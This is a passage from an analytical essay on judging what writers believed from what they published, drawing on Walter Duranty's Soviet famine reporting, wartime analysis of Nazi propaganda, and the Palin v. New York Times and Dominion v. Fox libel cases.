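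Lyons had turned against the Soviet government by then. In *The Pulitzer Prize the NYT Should Not Have Won*, the historian Mark von Hagen (2003) warns that Duranty's biographers relied too heavily on hostile colleagues, especially Lyons and Muggeridge, and describes much of their material as innuendo and speculation. However, Lyons's account of the hotel meeting is more believable because he was confessing to his own misconduct as well as accusing others.

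In Jennings's model, the pressure against cabling a plain report of famine was almost irresistible, so the absence of one from Duranty's cables is almost no evidence of what he believed. William Henry Chamberlin, who wrote for the Christian Science Monitor and the Manchester Guardian, privately estimated 4–5 million deaths after his own tour that autumn. He too left the figure out of his articles, even though he had long since lost his sympathy for the Soviet government. But he did report "quite abnormal mortality" in October, so correspondents still had some choice of words.

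In 1931 Duranty told A. W. Kliefoth of the American embassy in Berlin that, by agreement with the Times and the Soviet authorities, his official dispatches always reflected "the official opinion of the Soviet regime and not his own". Mace points out that the Times never printed such a disclaimer. If Duranty meant his statement to Kliefoth literally, his Moscow dispatches are very poor evidence of his beliefs, though he may still have agreed with what they said.

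### Why he might have written it

Duranty may simply have believed what he wrote. He had seen many false alarms, and he gave reasons for distrusting this one. He also predicted that food conditions would improve in every village, which was a risky thing to volunteer if he knew that people were starving, though the travel ban made it hard to check. The main evidence against this is how much his colleagues and the embassies knew. A week later he wrote that growing industrial output proved the food shortage was less grave than people had thought. Jones's great-nephew, who published both articles online, thinks the second shows that Duranty was deliberately deceiving readers, but Duranty would also have repeated the claim if he believed it.

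Duranty may instead have known that his report was wrong and wanted to protect his access. The December warning, the visa rules and Lyons's account of the hotel meeting all support this, as does the change in his story. In August he admitted "deaths and actual starvation" in some districts, and according to Mace he made such admissions only after others had been more explicit. Some colleagues suspected that the Soviet government was paying him or had some other hold over him, but the evidence for that is mostly gossip.

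There is also good evidence that Duranty sympathised with the Soviet government. When he accepted his Pulitzer Prize in 1932, he said that he believed in Bolshevism for Russia, though not for the United States. The historian J. Arch Getty, reviewing a biography of Duranty in the London Review of Books, argues that Duranty admired Soviet modernisation without caring for socialism, and that he slanted the famine news to encourage American recognition of the Soviet Union. Getty adds that we may never know exactly what Duranty believed. Sympathy could certainly lead a journalist to deny the famine without pressure from a censor. In the spring of 1933 Louis Fischer, who wrote for The Nation, told a college audience in California that there was no starvation in Russia.

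While a correspondent was in Moscow, sympathy and self-interest were both reasons to write the same article, so it is hard to tell which one motivated him. What correspondents wrote after leaving is more revealing. Chamberlin gave up his post in March 1934 and described a major famine in a book that October, and Lyons published his confession three years later. Duranty left his post in April 1934, but his 1935 memoir contained no apology. This is some evidence that his motive was sympathy, or pride, rather than access. It would be stronger evidence if he hadn't kept going back as a special correspondent, which still required Soviet permission.

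The memoir also suggests that he may have deceived himself. Duranty wrote that he had tried to think like a "true-blue Stalinist" in order to understand the Stalinists, and had "succeeded only too well". Someone who thought this way might have found comfort in the difference between starvation and diseases due to malnutrition. But this explanation was also convenient for Duranty, because it made him look gullible rather than dishonest. In 1949 he claimed to have reported the famine at the time, but his Times dispatches don't support that claim.

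These explanations can be combined, because two mainly concern what Duranty believed and the other two what he wanted. He could have sympathised with the government and known about the famine, or sympathised with it and persuaded himself that there was none. The March article fits both possibilities, so it underdetermines what he believed. Given the outside evidence as well, he probably knew that hunger was killing people on a large scale and chose words to make this sound less alarming, though his motives are much less certain.

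### The Pulitzer board's decision

In 2003 Ukrainian organisations campaigned for the Pulitzer board to revoke Duranty's prize and sent the board more than 15,000 postcards, according to PBS (2003). The prize was for thirteen articles from 1931, before the famine. The board refused after studying the matter for over six months.

The Pulitzer Prize Board's *Statement on Walter Duranty's 1932 Prize* (2003) explains that the award is for particular articles, not for a writer's character or whole career. The board therefore did not consider the famine reports. It agreed that the 1931 articles fell seriously short of "today's standards for foreign reporting", but found no "clear and convincing evidence of deliberate deception". In American law, "clear and convincing" is a stricter test than "more likely than not" and a looser one than "beyond reasonable doubt". The board thought this test appropriate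 because revoking a prize after 71 years, when nobody involved could reply, would be a momentous step.

The Times had meanwhile asked von Hagen to assess Duranty's work. He read much of the 1931 reporting and found "a serious lack of balance". Duranty took most of his material from Soviet newspapers and speeches, and thought official statistics were accurate to within 3–5%, though the government had purged its statisticians in the 1920s. He also played down the peasants' violent resistance to collectivisation. Von Hagen found it hard to imagine that Duranty hadn't heard about the opposition to Stalin's policies, since Duranty regularly visited cities where well-informed Russian exiles would have told him about it.

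This comes close to an accusation of dishonesty, but most of the report is about the quality of the work. Von Hagen called for the board to revoke the prize only afterwards, in a newspaper interview. The Times's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger Jr., compared revocation to the Stalinist habit of airbrushing people out of history. Von Hagen answered, in a letter reproduced in *More on Walter Duranty's Pulitzer* (Hoy, 2003), that the people Stalin airbrushed had already been murdered, imprisoned or exiled.

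Critics attacked both parts of the board's reasoning. *Times Lied, Millions Died* (2003) objected to the phrase "today's standards", arguing that work this careless and distorted was a disgrace in 1931 too. A later critic complained in the History News Network that the board had offered no proof for its finding about deception. The statement gives only a conclusion, so outsiders can't tell what evidence the board considered or how it weighed that evidence.

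Much of the disagreement was about Duranty's state of mind. Fulford (2003), in the National Post article *Duranty was Stalin's spin doctor*, called the prize-winning work "persistently dishonest". Kirkpatrick, in the Times's own news story, *Pulitzer Board Won't Void '32 Award to Times Writer*, described the articles as discredited for being "too credulous of Soviet propaganda". A credulous reporter believes what he repeats, so he may badly mislead his readers, but he doesn't deliberately deceive them.

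The critics' best evidence is probably what Duranty told Kliefoth, because it dates from the same year as the prize articles and concerns his general practice. The board's statement doesn't mention it. But Duranty's remark may not apply to the eleven-part series that made up most of the entry, since he was then on holiday in western Europe and cabled at least the opening article from Paris, where no Soviet censor had to approve it. *Red Russia of Today Ruled by Stalinism, Not by Communism* (Duranty, 1931) appeared under a headline about Stalin's return to the autocracy of the early tsars. *Soviet Censorship Hurts Russia Most* (Duranty, 1931) discussed the censorship openly, though Duranty thought it mild. He still needed a visa to go back to Moscow, but the series is probably a better guide to his own opinions than the famine article is. Judging by the series, he may well have known that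 Stalin's government was harsh and thought that Russia needed it.

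## Wartime analysts who read intentions from the Nazi press and radio

If Duranty's Moscow dispatches gave the Soviet government's opinion and not his own, as he told Kliefoth, they were poor evidence of what he thought but good evidence of what the government wanted foreigners to think. During the Second World War the US government paid analysts to read German news in this way. The analysts wanted to know what Hitler and his ministers believed about the war and planned to do next, and had little interest in the journalists and announcers themselves.

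Alexander George was one of these analysts. In his book *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), he checked his and his colleagues' inferences against German records captured afterwards. He concluded that 81% of the inferences were accurate, according to the CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), an internal memorandum on the history of this work. No one has checked NewsInt's labels in a similar way.

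The analysts worked for a monitoring service that the Federal Communications Commission, the American radio regulator, ran from February 1941. Harold Graves, who organised it, recalled that he had no idea how to analyse foreign propaganda until someone suggested that a scientific approach meant classifying and counting. The German section soon found that it could do without counting. Its head, the refugee sociologist Hans Speier, made his staff separate authoritative statements from lesser commentary. He took his general approach from a 1941 essay by another refugee, Leo Strauss, on reading between the lines of texts written under repression. Strauss was mainly interested in writers who hid their meaning from rulers, whereas Speier's section looked for what the rulers themselves had given away.

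### Direct and indirect inference

George distinguished two methods. In the direct method, an analyst looks for a regular link between a feature of the content and the state of mind or situation behind it. Graves gave Congress an example in 1944. A boy comes home from a fight, and when his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair. They know that he lost. Similarly, Graves said, when German radio broadcasts atrocity stories, the war may be going badly for Germany.

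An analyst needs a record of earlier broadcasts to show that the link between words and action is real. The CIA memorandum gives two later examples from China. In 1971 the Chinese foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American planes in its airspace. Retaliation had not followed any of the previous 495, so an analyst could safely expect none this time. A common rule of thumb estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened and dividing by two more than the number of times it could have happened, which here gives 1 in 497. In December 1978 China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats that it had not used since it invaded India in 1962. Two months later it invaded Vietnam. An invasion had followed the one earlier known use of these threats, so the same rule gives a chance of two thirds. That would drop to a half if someone found a single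 earlier use that had led to nothing.

George thought that regularities this dependable were rare, and that analysts usually had to use the indirect method. It relies on a model of how propaganda comes about:

situation → leaders' estimates → their expectations → policy → propaganda goal → technique → content

The analyst works backwards from the content, asking first what the propagandists were trying to achieve by saying this to this audience at this time, and then what the leaders must have believed or decided for that to be a sensible goal. The propaganda goal is what the leaders meant people to accept, their estimates and expectations are beliefs, and their policy is an intention. The method is a form of inverse planning, with several stages between the leaders' thinking and the propaganda.

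An error at any stage can ruin the conclusion. If an inference has four steps and each is right 95% of the time, all four will be right 81% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the figure is only 41%. So George's score suggests either that the analysts were remarkably good at each step or that many of their inferences were short ones, which perhaps stopped at the propaganda goal. (They could also reach a true conclusion by a faulty route, as when two errors cancel out.)

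### The promised secret weapons

The best-known success came from British propaganda analysts. In 1943, as Allied bombers wrecked German cities, German propaganda promised retaliation with new weapons. The obvious suspicion was that the promise was a bluff to keep up morale.

The content was the promise itself, and its goal was easy to guess, since people under bombardment want to hear that the enemy will suffer too. But the Nazis could have had that goal whether or not the weapon was real. To judge whether it was, the British relied on an assumption about Nazi strategy. According to the CIA's book review *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, they assumed that German propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power. They concluded that Germany's leaders really did have some sort of new weapon.

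The assumption made sense at that stage of the war. *Nazi Domestic Propaganda and Popular Response, 1943-45* (Kirwin, 1979) describes how, after the defeat at Stalingrad, Germans noticed a growing gap between propaganda and events, trusted official news less, and turned to rumours, soldiers' stories and foreign radio. Promising a wonder weapon that never appeared would have damaged that trust further.

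Some invented numbers show how much the conclusion depends on the assumed rate of bluffing. Suppose an analyst initially gives a 30% chance that the leaders believe they have a new weapon, and thinks they would make such promises 60 times in 100 if they believed it. If they would make the same promises 10 times in 100 without believing it, the broadcasts raise the probability of belief to 72%. If they would do so 50 times in 100, the same broadcasts raise it only to 34%.

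The British assumed that Goebbels, the propaganda minister, would be careful not to raise hopes more than three months before he could satisfy them. In late 1943, they inferred from this and from shifts in the propaganda that the German leaders expected to use the weapon between mid-January and mid-April 1944.

The first V-1 flying bombs hit England in June 1944, two months later than the analysts' inference suggested. The inference could still be right, because it was about what German leaders expected in 1943, and Allied bombing of the launch sites had since delayed the attack. Testing it requires German planning documents from 1943, since the date of the first launch is only indirect evidence.

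The Royal Air Force had bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde in August 1943, so other branches of British intelligence already knew that Germany was developing something. Someone may have told the British propaganda analysts. If so, their prior was much higher than 30%, and the broadcasts contributed less to their conclusion. The American analysts did less well with German propaganda about the same weapons.

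### The landings in North Africa

In another failure, the analysts were watching for signs about the wrong region. Before American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria in November 1942, the American analysts had been studying German propaganda for clues to where the Nazi leaders expected the Allies to open a second front. According to the CIA review, nobody had briefed them to look for concern about North Africa, so they kept looking for signs of what the Nazis thought about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

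The analysts could infer from German comment on a possible invasion whether the propagandists wanted to reassure people or prepare them for a battle, and from that how worried the leaders were. This reasoning might have been sound, but it could reach only expectations about the Channel and the north. One of the possible answers was missing, as in the table for Henning's drug story.

Even with the right question, the analysts might have found nothing. George discusses the possibility that leaders will forgo propaganda to prepare the public if it would reveal their plans. Leaders may also keep quiet about what they fear. *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a history of American propaganda analysis, describes how US Army monitors listened to German broadcasts for any hint that the Germans expected the Allied landing in Italy. They heard none, which was encouraging but not conclusive. Suppose German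 radio would give no hint 95% of the time if the Germans expected nothing, and 70% of the time if they knew and were keeping quiet. The silence would then favour the view that they expected nothing by less than 1.4 to 1.

A government most wants to predict surprise attacks, but its enemy has the most reason to keep quiet about them. The CIA review notes that inferences about the aims of a major action are also valuable to policymakers after the action has begun. By then the enemy's leaders have to explain the action to their own people, so analysts have more material to analyze.

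### Counting words or reading closely

Harold Lasswell, a political scientist who ran a parallel project at the Library of Congress, thought that analysts should use quantitative methods. Franzosi's *Content Analysis Introduction* quotes him contrasting exact methods with an approach that was "qualitative, impressionistic and conjectural". The radio analysts tried a complex system of codes and counts designed by the psychologist Jerome Bruner and others, but the service gave it up. Lasswell's own methods required too much simplification and took too long for people with a deadline. One of his colleagues later conceded that the radio analysts, though "much more intuitive", had considerable success in anticipating German actions.

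George thought there were also reasons of principle to read closely rather than count. A single phrase may be more informative than a hundred repetitions of another, and often what matters is whether a phrase appears at all. An analyst who counts has to choose the categories before knowing which wording will matter, and the meaning of a category may change when the propagandists change their strategy. China's "serious warnings" about planes would have scored very high in any count of hostile language, though they meant almost nothing. The threats to Vietnam were very significant because China had not used them for 16 years.

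However, someone could notice that only because the service kept systematic files of earlier statements. Establishing that a phrase has been absent for 16 years is a kind of counting. George himself thought the wartime analysts should have used quantitative procedures for certain aspects of the propaganda, and the CIA review argued that the real question was how best to combine the two approaches for each problem. Terrazas reports that the service began systematic counts of Chinese Communist broadcasts in October 1952.

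George's 81% is therefore weaker evidence for close reading than it seems. It shows that analysts who mostly didn't count were often right. To show that they did better than Lasswell would have, someone would have to score both methods on the same broadcasts.

### Can content support inferences about its source?

The argument about counting was partly about what content analysis is for. In an influential 1952 textbook, Bernard Berelson defined it as the objective, systematic and quantitative description of "manifest" content, meaning what is on the surface of a text. Two people who count the word "retaliation" in the same newspaper should get the same number, even if they disagree about Goebbels. Berelson included writers' intentions among the things researchers might study, but his definition covered only description, so inferring intentions was a further step.

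Klaus Krippendorff's chapter *Validity in Content Analysis* describes the field as making replicable and valid inferences from communications to their context. In the preface to his later textbook, *Content Analysis* (2004), he recalls urging colleagues to abandon their "shallow counting game". He objects to treating a message as a container that carries its meaning from one place to another. He argues that analysts who report what a text contains have already relied on some context to interpret it. He thinks they should say which context they used, defend the rule that leads from the text to the conclusion, and name the evidence that could prove it wrong.

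Berelson's definition allows clean measurement, but we couldn't learn from even a perfect count of the word "retaliation" whether Goebbels believed in the weapon. Krippendorff's definition covers what the wartime analysts were doing, but it sets stricter requirements, which they could hardly meet until someone captured the records.

Intelligence officials had a similar dispute after the war. The CIA's Office of Current Intelligence argued that propaganda analysts should report only on the nature and direction of the propaganda, and called any conclusion beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". A study by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military, recommended that propaganda analysts keep drawing their own conclusions, separately from the political analysts, to provide independent evidence. If they first read everyone else's reports, their agreement would add little evidence.

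A case from the Korean War supports RAND's view. On 1 November 1950 American intelligence organisations were reporting about 18,000 Chinese "volunteers" in North Korea. The propaganda analysts put the number at 100,000 or more, based only on how unusual China's propaganda campaign was. Terrazas describes their estimate as fairly accurate. A government does not need to prepare its whole population for a small expedition, so the scale of the campaign was evidence of a large commitment. An analyst who had started from the figure of 18,000 might have found some other explanation for the campaign.

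### What the 81% measures

George could score an inference only if the records showed what the leaders had believed or decided. The accuracy of all the analysts' inferences, including those he couldn't score, is

0.81f + u(1 − f)

where f is the share he could score and u is the accuracy of the rest. If f were 60% and the others were right half the time, the overall figure would be 69%. These values are invented, and the unscored inferences could also have been better than the scored ones.

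There is some reason to think the inferences George could not check were worse than those he could. He relied especially on Goebbels's diaries, which should be very good evidence of what the propaganda was meant to achieve but are a less direct source for what Hitler and the generals had decided. If the records were fullest about propaganda goals, the inferences George could check most easily were also those that needed the fewest steps of reasoning. A separate problem is that vague inferences, such as "The leaders are increasingly concerned about morale," would be hard to disprove with any set of documents from Germany in 1943.

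The diaries also need to be read with some caution, because Goebbels expected to publish them and so had a reputation to protect even when writing about his private aims. They are still far better outside evidence than Duranty's memoir, because Goebbels wrote them at the time and could not adjust them to fit what the Allies would later say about him.

We also need to know how often someone would have guessed right without listening to the radio. A person who called every tweet in the iSarcasm test sincere would also have been right 81% of the time. Many guesses about wartime Germany were similarly safe, such as that its leaders wanted to split the Allies or feared a war on two fronts. George's 20 case studies reconstruct the analysts' reasoning on hard questions, including whether Germany would launch an offensive in Russia in 1943, so a reader can see whether a conclusion came from the broadcasts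 or from common sense.

George had worked with the analysts he was scoring, and he knew how the war had ended. Either could have made him score them too generously without noticing. A better test would give the inferences and the documents to separate scorers who didn't know which analyst had written each inference, and would mix in some plausible inferences that no analyst had made.

Germany was also an unusual case because it lost and the victors seized its files. According to the CIA memorandum, nobody has published a comparable study of the analysts who covered other countries during the war. We therefore have no score of this kind for the people who read the Soviet press, the subject of much of the later work. CIA assessments concluded that analyzing earlier propaganda would have predicted Yugoslavia's break with the Soviet bloc, potentially several weeks in advance, but warning signs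 are much easier to find once we know the event happened.

George then used the wartime work to draw up methods for others to follow. According to the abstract of his article *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (1956), he tried to reconstruct and codify the methods that analysts "had successfully applied". Drawing on successes is a sensible way to write a manual, but it doesn't show how reliable the methods are. If analysts reasoned the same way when they were wrong, people who followed the manual would learn their errors too.

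### Goebbels and the people who wrote for him

These inferences worked as well as they did because Goebbels's ministry gave the German press daily instructions on what to print and how to present it. When many newspapers changed their tone on the same day, an analyst could reasonably look for a single decision behind the change. In a free press, the same pattern might only mean that a news agency had sent them all the same story.

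The analysts also knew roughly what the propagandists wanted, which was to win the war and to keep Germans working and fighting. This gave them the kind of assumption about desires that Armstrong and Mindermann showed nobody can get from behaviour alone. Because those desires were more or less fixed, the analysts could treat a change in the propaganda as evidence of a change in beliefs or plans, but we can't fix Reyes's desires in this way.

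The analysts also had a great deal to read, because broadcasts arrived every day. Some were aimed at Germans and others at foreigners, and the differences between them were often revealing. People who knew Germany well could tell an odd phrase from an ordinary one, but expertise can't replace a long series of texts. An expert on Marlow politics who read one story about the library would have nothing to compare it with unless he had also read the paper's earlier coverage of the council.

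Central control of the German press made it easier for British analysts to infer the leaders' intentions from an article, but harder to infer the journalist's beliefs. A reporter who wrote about the coming retaliation in 1943 was following instructions, and refusing was dangerous. In Jennings's model, the pressure on him was close to 1, so his article was almost no evidence of whether he believed in the weapon. He might have thought it was a bluff while Goebbels, who ordered the article, was waiting impatiently for the first launch.

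Even "the German leaders" is a simplification, because Hitler, Goebbels and the generals didn't always agree or know the same things. Goebbels could only promise what other people had told him to expect. If the engineers had given him too optimistic a date for the new weapons, the British could have inferred that date correctly from his propaganda and still expected the attack too early.

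## Two libel suits: Palin v. The New York Times and Dominion v. Fox News

Alexander George could score the wartime analysts only because the victors had seized the German files. During discovery, a stage of an American libel suit, the plaintiff can demand the publisher's files and question their writers under oath. When Sarah Palin sued The New York Times and Dominion Voting Systems sued Fox News, discovery produced drafts, emails and text messages from the days in dispute. Both suits depended on whether particular people had believed what they published.

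### What a public figure has to prove

Belief matters in these cases because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 the Times printed a civil rights advertisement that contained several errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and an Alabama jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials can't win damages for a falsehood about their official conduct unless they prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures.

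Despite its name, actual malice is about belief, not desire. An editor who prints a false and damaging story about a senator is protected if he believes the story but not if he knows it is false, whether he loathes the senator or admires him. The Court feared that critics of officials would stay silent if an honest mistake could ruin them. Justice Hugo Black thought the rule gave critics too little protection and called it "at best an evanescent protection", according to excerpts published by the National Constitution Center.

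The U.S. Supreme Court explained recklessness in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968). Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, had read out on television a union member's answers to his questions. One answer falsely implicated a deputy sheriff in a union leader's alleged misdeeds. St. Amant had checked nothing, and thought he wasn't responsible for the claim because he was only quoting. The Court ruled that this did not prove recklessness, which required evidence that he "had serious doubts" about the truth of what he published. The test is not what a prudent person would have done, and failing to investigate does not by itself show bad faith (Kirtley, 2009, *St. Amant v. Thompson*).

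Under this test, someone who never wonders whether a story is true is safer than someone who wonders and prints it anyway. Justice Byron White, who wrote the opinion, acknowledged the objection that the test "puts a premium on ignorance", but added that defendants can't win just by swearing that they believed the story. Jurors may infer serious doubts if the defendant made the story up, relied on an unverified anonymous phone call or had obvious reasons to distrust the source. They may also infer them if the claim is so improbable that only a reckless person would have repeated it. A juror could draw only this last inference largely from the text.

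In Herbert v. Lando (1979), the Court allowed plaintiffs to ask journalists what they had been thinking. Anthony Herbert, a retired army officer, had sued over a CBS television report about his claims that the army had covered up war crimes in Vietnam. The producer, Barry Lando, gave testimony that filled nearly 3,000 pages of transcript, but he refused to explain why he had left material out or whether he had believed the people he interviewed. He argued that the First Amendment protected the editorial process from such questions. The Court disagreed, reasoning that a plaintiff who has to prove a journalist's state of mind can hardly do so without asking about it.

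Journalists rarely admit to having doubted a story, so most plaintiffs need circumstantial evidence. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), an Ohio newspaper had reported a woman's allegation that a candidate for judge offered her and her sister jobs and a trip to Florida in return for their help. The paper never interviewed the sister, who was the most important witness, and nobody there listened to a tape the candidate had supplied. The Supreme Court found the evidence sufficient and upheld a verdict against the paper. It held that failing to investigate doesn't prove actual malice, but deliberately avoiding the truth can, because people usually avoid a fact only if they suspect what it is.

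The plaintiff has to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, the standard that the Pulitzer board borrowed for Duranty. The standard applies to how likely the jurors think it is that the publisher had serious doubts about the statement, which is separate from how likely the publisher thought it was that the statement was false. Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but suppose it means 75%. A juror who thought it 60% likely that an editor had lied outright would have to find in the editor's favour, while a juror who was 90% sure that the editor had serious doubts would find against him, even if the editor had never been certain that the statement was false.

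The plaintiff must also show whose belief counts. In *Sullivan*, news stories in the Times's own files contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that the stories proved nothing unless the people responsible for the advertisement knew about them. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, stated the modern rule in *Palin v. New York Times Co.* (2024). When several people contributed to a statement, the plaintiff must identify the person responsible for publishing it and prove what that person believed.

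### The wording James Bennet added

On the morning of 14 June 2017, James Hodgkinson shot at Republican congressmen practising baseball in Virginia and seriously injured four people. That night the Times published "America's Lethal Politics", an editorial that compared the attack with Jared Loughner's in Arizona in January 2011. Loughner had killed six people and injured 13 others, including the Democratic congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords.

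Sarah Palin is a former governor of Alaska and a former Republican candidate for vice president. Ten months before the Arizona shooting, her political action committee published a map with crosshairs over 20 Democratic districts, including Giffords's. Nobody ever established a connection between the map and the shooting, which most people attributed to Loughner's severe mental illness.

Elizabeth Williamson, a writer for the Times, suggested the editorial and drafted it. James Bennet, who ran the opinion section, proposed asking whether "the rhetoric of demonization" incites people to such violence. He wrote that if there was evidence on the left of the kind of inciting hate speech he had "tended to associate with the right" before the Giffords shooting, the paper should deal with it. He also asked whether the Times had ever connected that shooting to incitement, and an assistant sent him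 three earlier pieces.

Bennet then rewrote Williamson's draft, and the two versions show what he added.

| Subject | Williamson's draft | After Bennet's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Loughner's motive | His "rage was nurtured in a vile political climate" | "the link to political incitement was clear" |
| Palin's map | Her committee had circulated it before the shooting | Almost unchanged, but now straight after the sentence about the link |
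| Comparison with 2017 | No claim about direct incitement | "no sign of incitement as direct as in the Giffords attack" |

Bennet apologised to Williamson for the heavy edit and asked her to take a look. Seven minutes later she replied that it looked great. Several colleagues also read the editorial and raised no concerns about these sentences. It went online at about 9:45 pm.

Within an hour Ross Douthat, a columnist at the paper, emailed Bennet to say he was baffled, since there was no evidence that Palin or anyone else had incited Loughner. Bennet promised to look into it the next day. He said he understood the map to have put a gun sight over Giffords's district, but he wasn't saying political rhetoric had caused the violence in either case. At 11:38 pm he texted Williamson to ask, "Do we have it right?" She didn't answer that night. The next day the Times corrected the editorial, acknowledging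 that nobody had established a link between political rhetoric and Loughner's attack. The editorial had also said that the crosshairs covered pictures of the politicians, an error already in Williamson's draft, and a second correction explained that they had covered districts.

### What Bennet may have believed

Palin argued that Bennet either knew the claim was false or had good reason to doubt it. He conceded that he "must have read" the three earlier pieces. In one, the columnist Frank Rich had written that nobody knew whether Loughner had seen the map. In another, the Times's editorial board had called it "facile and mistaken" to attribute the shooting directly to Republicans. The draft also linked to an ABC News article, which reported that no one had connected the map to the shooting. Williamson testified that someone who rewrote a passage was mainly responsible for checking it.

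Bennet might also have known from his previous job as editor-in-chief of The Atlantic. In 2011, while he was there, the magazine's website carried articles dismissing the connection, and a colleague testified that Bennet could recall articles from years earlier. Palin had endorsed the opponent of his brother Michael, a Democratic senator, and two of the representatives whose districts were on the map had endorsed Michael.

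Asked why he hadn't researched whether Loughner had seen the map, Bennet testified that he "didn't think then and don't think now" that it had caused Loughner to act. This seemed to be Palin's best evidence, because if the editorial claimed that the map had caused him to act, Bennet was admitting that he published something he didn't believe. But Bennet added, "I didn't think we were saying that." He had given the same explanation at a hearing in 2017, when he said that he "was not thinking of it as a causal link", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *New York Times editor testifies in defamation suit*.

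As with Paul Henning's word "linked", whether Bennet believed what he wrote depends on what he meant by it. If he meant that the map had helped to cause the shooting, he has sworn that he didn't believe it. If he meant only that the right had used inciting language before the shooting, and that the map was an example, he probably did believe it. His email that morning, written before there was a draft to defend, suggests that he did.

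Most readers would still take the published sentences to mean that the map had helped to cause the shooting, as Douthat did, and an experienced editor should have noticed this. As a defendant, Bennet also had an obvious motive to testify that he meant something else. But he had drawn the same distinction in his reply to Douthat, about an hour and a half after publication and before anyone had sued. That reply is better evidence than his testimony because, although he may already have been embarrassed, he had hardly had time to work out a legal defence.

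The hyperlink is weaker evidence against Bennet than it first appears, because an editor who had read the ABC article and knew that it contradicted him would have had good reason to delete the link. Suppose such an editor would keep the link 20% of the time, and one who hadn't clicked on it would keep it 90% of the time. If we start with a 50% probability that Bennet had read the article, because checking it was his job, the surviving link lowers that probability to 18%.

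Bennet's text to Williamson has to be weighed separately for each kind of actual malice. Suppose an editor who knew the claim was false would send it 5 times in 100, one with serious doubts 30 times, and one with no doubts 40 times. The text would then be eight times as likely to come from an editor with no doubts as from one who knew the claim was false, but only a third more likely than from one with serious doubts. Only what Bennet thought before publication counts, and he sent the text after Douthat's complaint, so any doubt in it may have been less than an hour old.

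The evidence about his brother is ambiguous too. The appeals court thought a juror could infer a reason to dislike Palin, which would make a deliberate or reckless falsehood more likely. But people readily believe bad things about politicians they dislike, so dislike would also make a sincere mistake more likely.

The three earlier pieces still count against Bennet. He had them in front of him that day, and anyone who read them attentively should have hesitated before calling the link "clear". But he was probably in a hurry and wrote a vague belief about incitement as a definite claim about a crime. Bill Grueskin, a journalism professor at Columbia University, similarly told the Columbia Journalism Review that he didn't think the editing showed reckless disregard for the truth, but that it was "a reckless way to go about putting words on a page".

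### Two verdicts and an appeal

Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed Palin's suit in 2017 after hearing Bennet testify. An appeals court revived it in 2019, because Rakoff had relied on that testimony when he should have considered only whether Palin's complaint was plausible. The case reached a jury in February 2022. During deliberations, Rakoff ruled that no reasonable jury could find actual malice, but he let the jurors finish so that there would be a verdict if Palin appealed.

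The next morning the jurors asked Rakoff whether they could infer from an answer Bennet gave to his own side's lawyer that Bennet had doubted the statement. Rakoff told them that such an inference could contribute to Palin's case but couldn't prove it alone. About three hours later they unanimously found the Times and Bennet not liable. Several then mentioned that they had learned of Rakoff's ruling from news alerts on their phones before the verdict, though they said it had made no difference, according to the Lincoln Daily News' *Sarah Palin wins new trial in New York Times defamation case*.

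In August 2024 the Second Circuit set aside both the ruling and the verdict. It did not decide what Bennet had believed. Its objection was that Rakoff had decided this himself, by accepting Bennet's denials and choosing the innocent explanation of evidence that had two. It also found four faults with the trial:

- Rakoff had kept out the Atlantic website's articles and the evidence about Bennet's brother.
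- His answer to the jurors' question was wrong, because they could infer actual malice from something Bennet said and they believed.
- The phone alerts might have influenced them.
- He had told them that Palin must also prove that Bennet intended, or recklessly disregarded, the damaging meaning that readers would find in his words.

The last of these matters most for inferences about belief. When a statement has both an innocent meaning and a damaging one, other appeals courts require proof that the writer meant the damaging one. The Second Circuit held that the editorial had only one meaning, so Palin didn't have to prove that Bennet meant it. In effect, the test is whether the writer himself believed what ordinary readers would take his words to mean. This works well when he understands his words as readers do, but badly when he sincerely believes what he meant to write and would reject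 what he wrote, because he never considered the claim he is supposed to have doubted.

At the second trial, in April 2025, Bennet took responsibility for rushing the editorial and tearfully apologised to Palin, Fox News reported. The new jury also found the defendants not liable, after deliberating for a little over two hours (Michigan Public, 2025). Rakoff refused Palin's request to overturn the verdict or hold a third trial, the Associated Press (2025) reported on 15 December. She appealed again, then dropped the appeal early in 2026 to enter court-ordered mediation. Law&Crime understood at the time that the parties had not settled and expected Palin to resume the appeal by 10 April if they still had not.

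Palin had also argued that the actual malice rule was no longer good law. The Second Circuit refused to reconsider it, partly because she hadn't raised the point in her first appeal. The Supreme Court also declined to reconsider the rule in June 2026, when it rejected an appeal from the law professor Alan Dershowitz, who was trying to revive a suit against CNN, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*.

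### What Fox broadcast and what its hosts thought

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, his lawyers and supporters claimed that Dominion's voting machines had switched votes to Joe Biden. Fox News and Fox Business repeatedly had them on air. Dominion sued for $1.6 billion, and in February 2023 it filed a long selection of what Fox's hosts and executives had written at the time or later said under oath. Sidney Powell, who appears throughout, was a lawyer promoting the claims, and Mike Lindell is a pillow manufacturer who supported Trump.

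| Host | On air | In private or under oath |
|---|---|---|
| Maria Bartiromo | On 8 November 2020 she interviewed Powell, who said that computers had been flipping votes | The day before, Powell had forwarded her an email from a source who wrote that the wind talked to her |
| Tucker Carlson | On 19 November he told viewers that Powell had sent him no evidence, but on 26 January 2021 he let Lindell repeat claims about Dominion | On 18 November he wrote to another host, Laura Ingraham, "Sidney Powell is lying" |
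| Sean Hannity | On 30 November he gave Powell airtime for her claims | He testified that he "did not believe it for one second" |

Rupert Murdoch, whose family controlled Fox, watched a press conference by Powell and Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani on 19 November and called it "really crazy stuff" in an email. Fox accused Dominion of quoting selectively and out of context.

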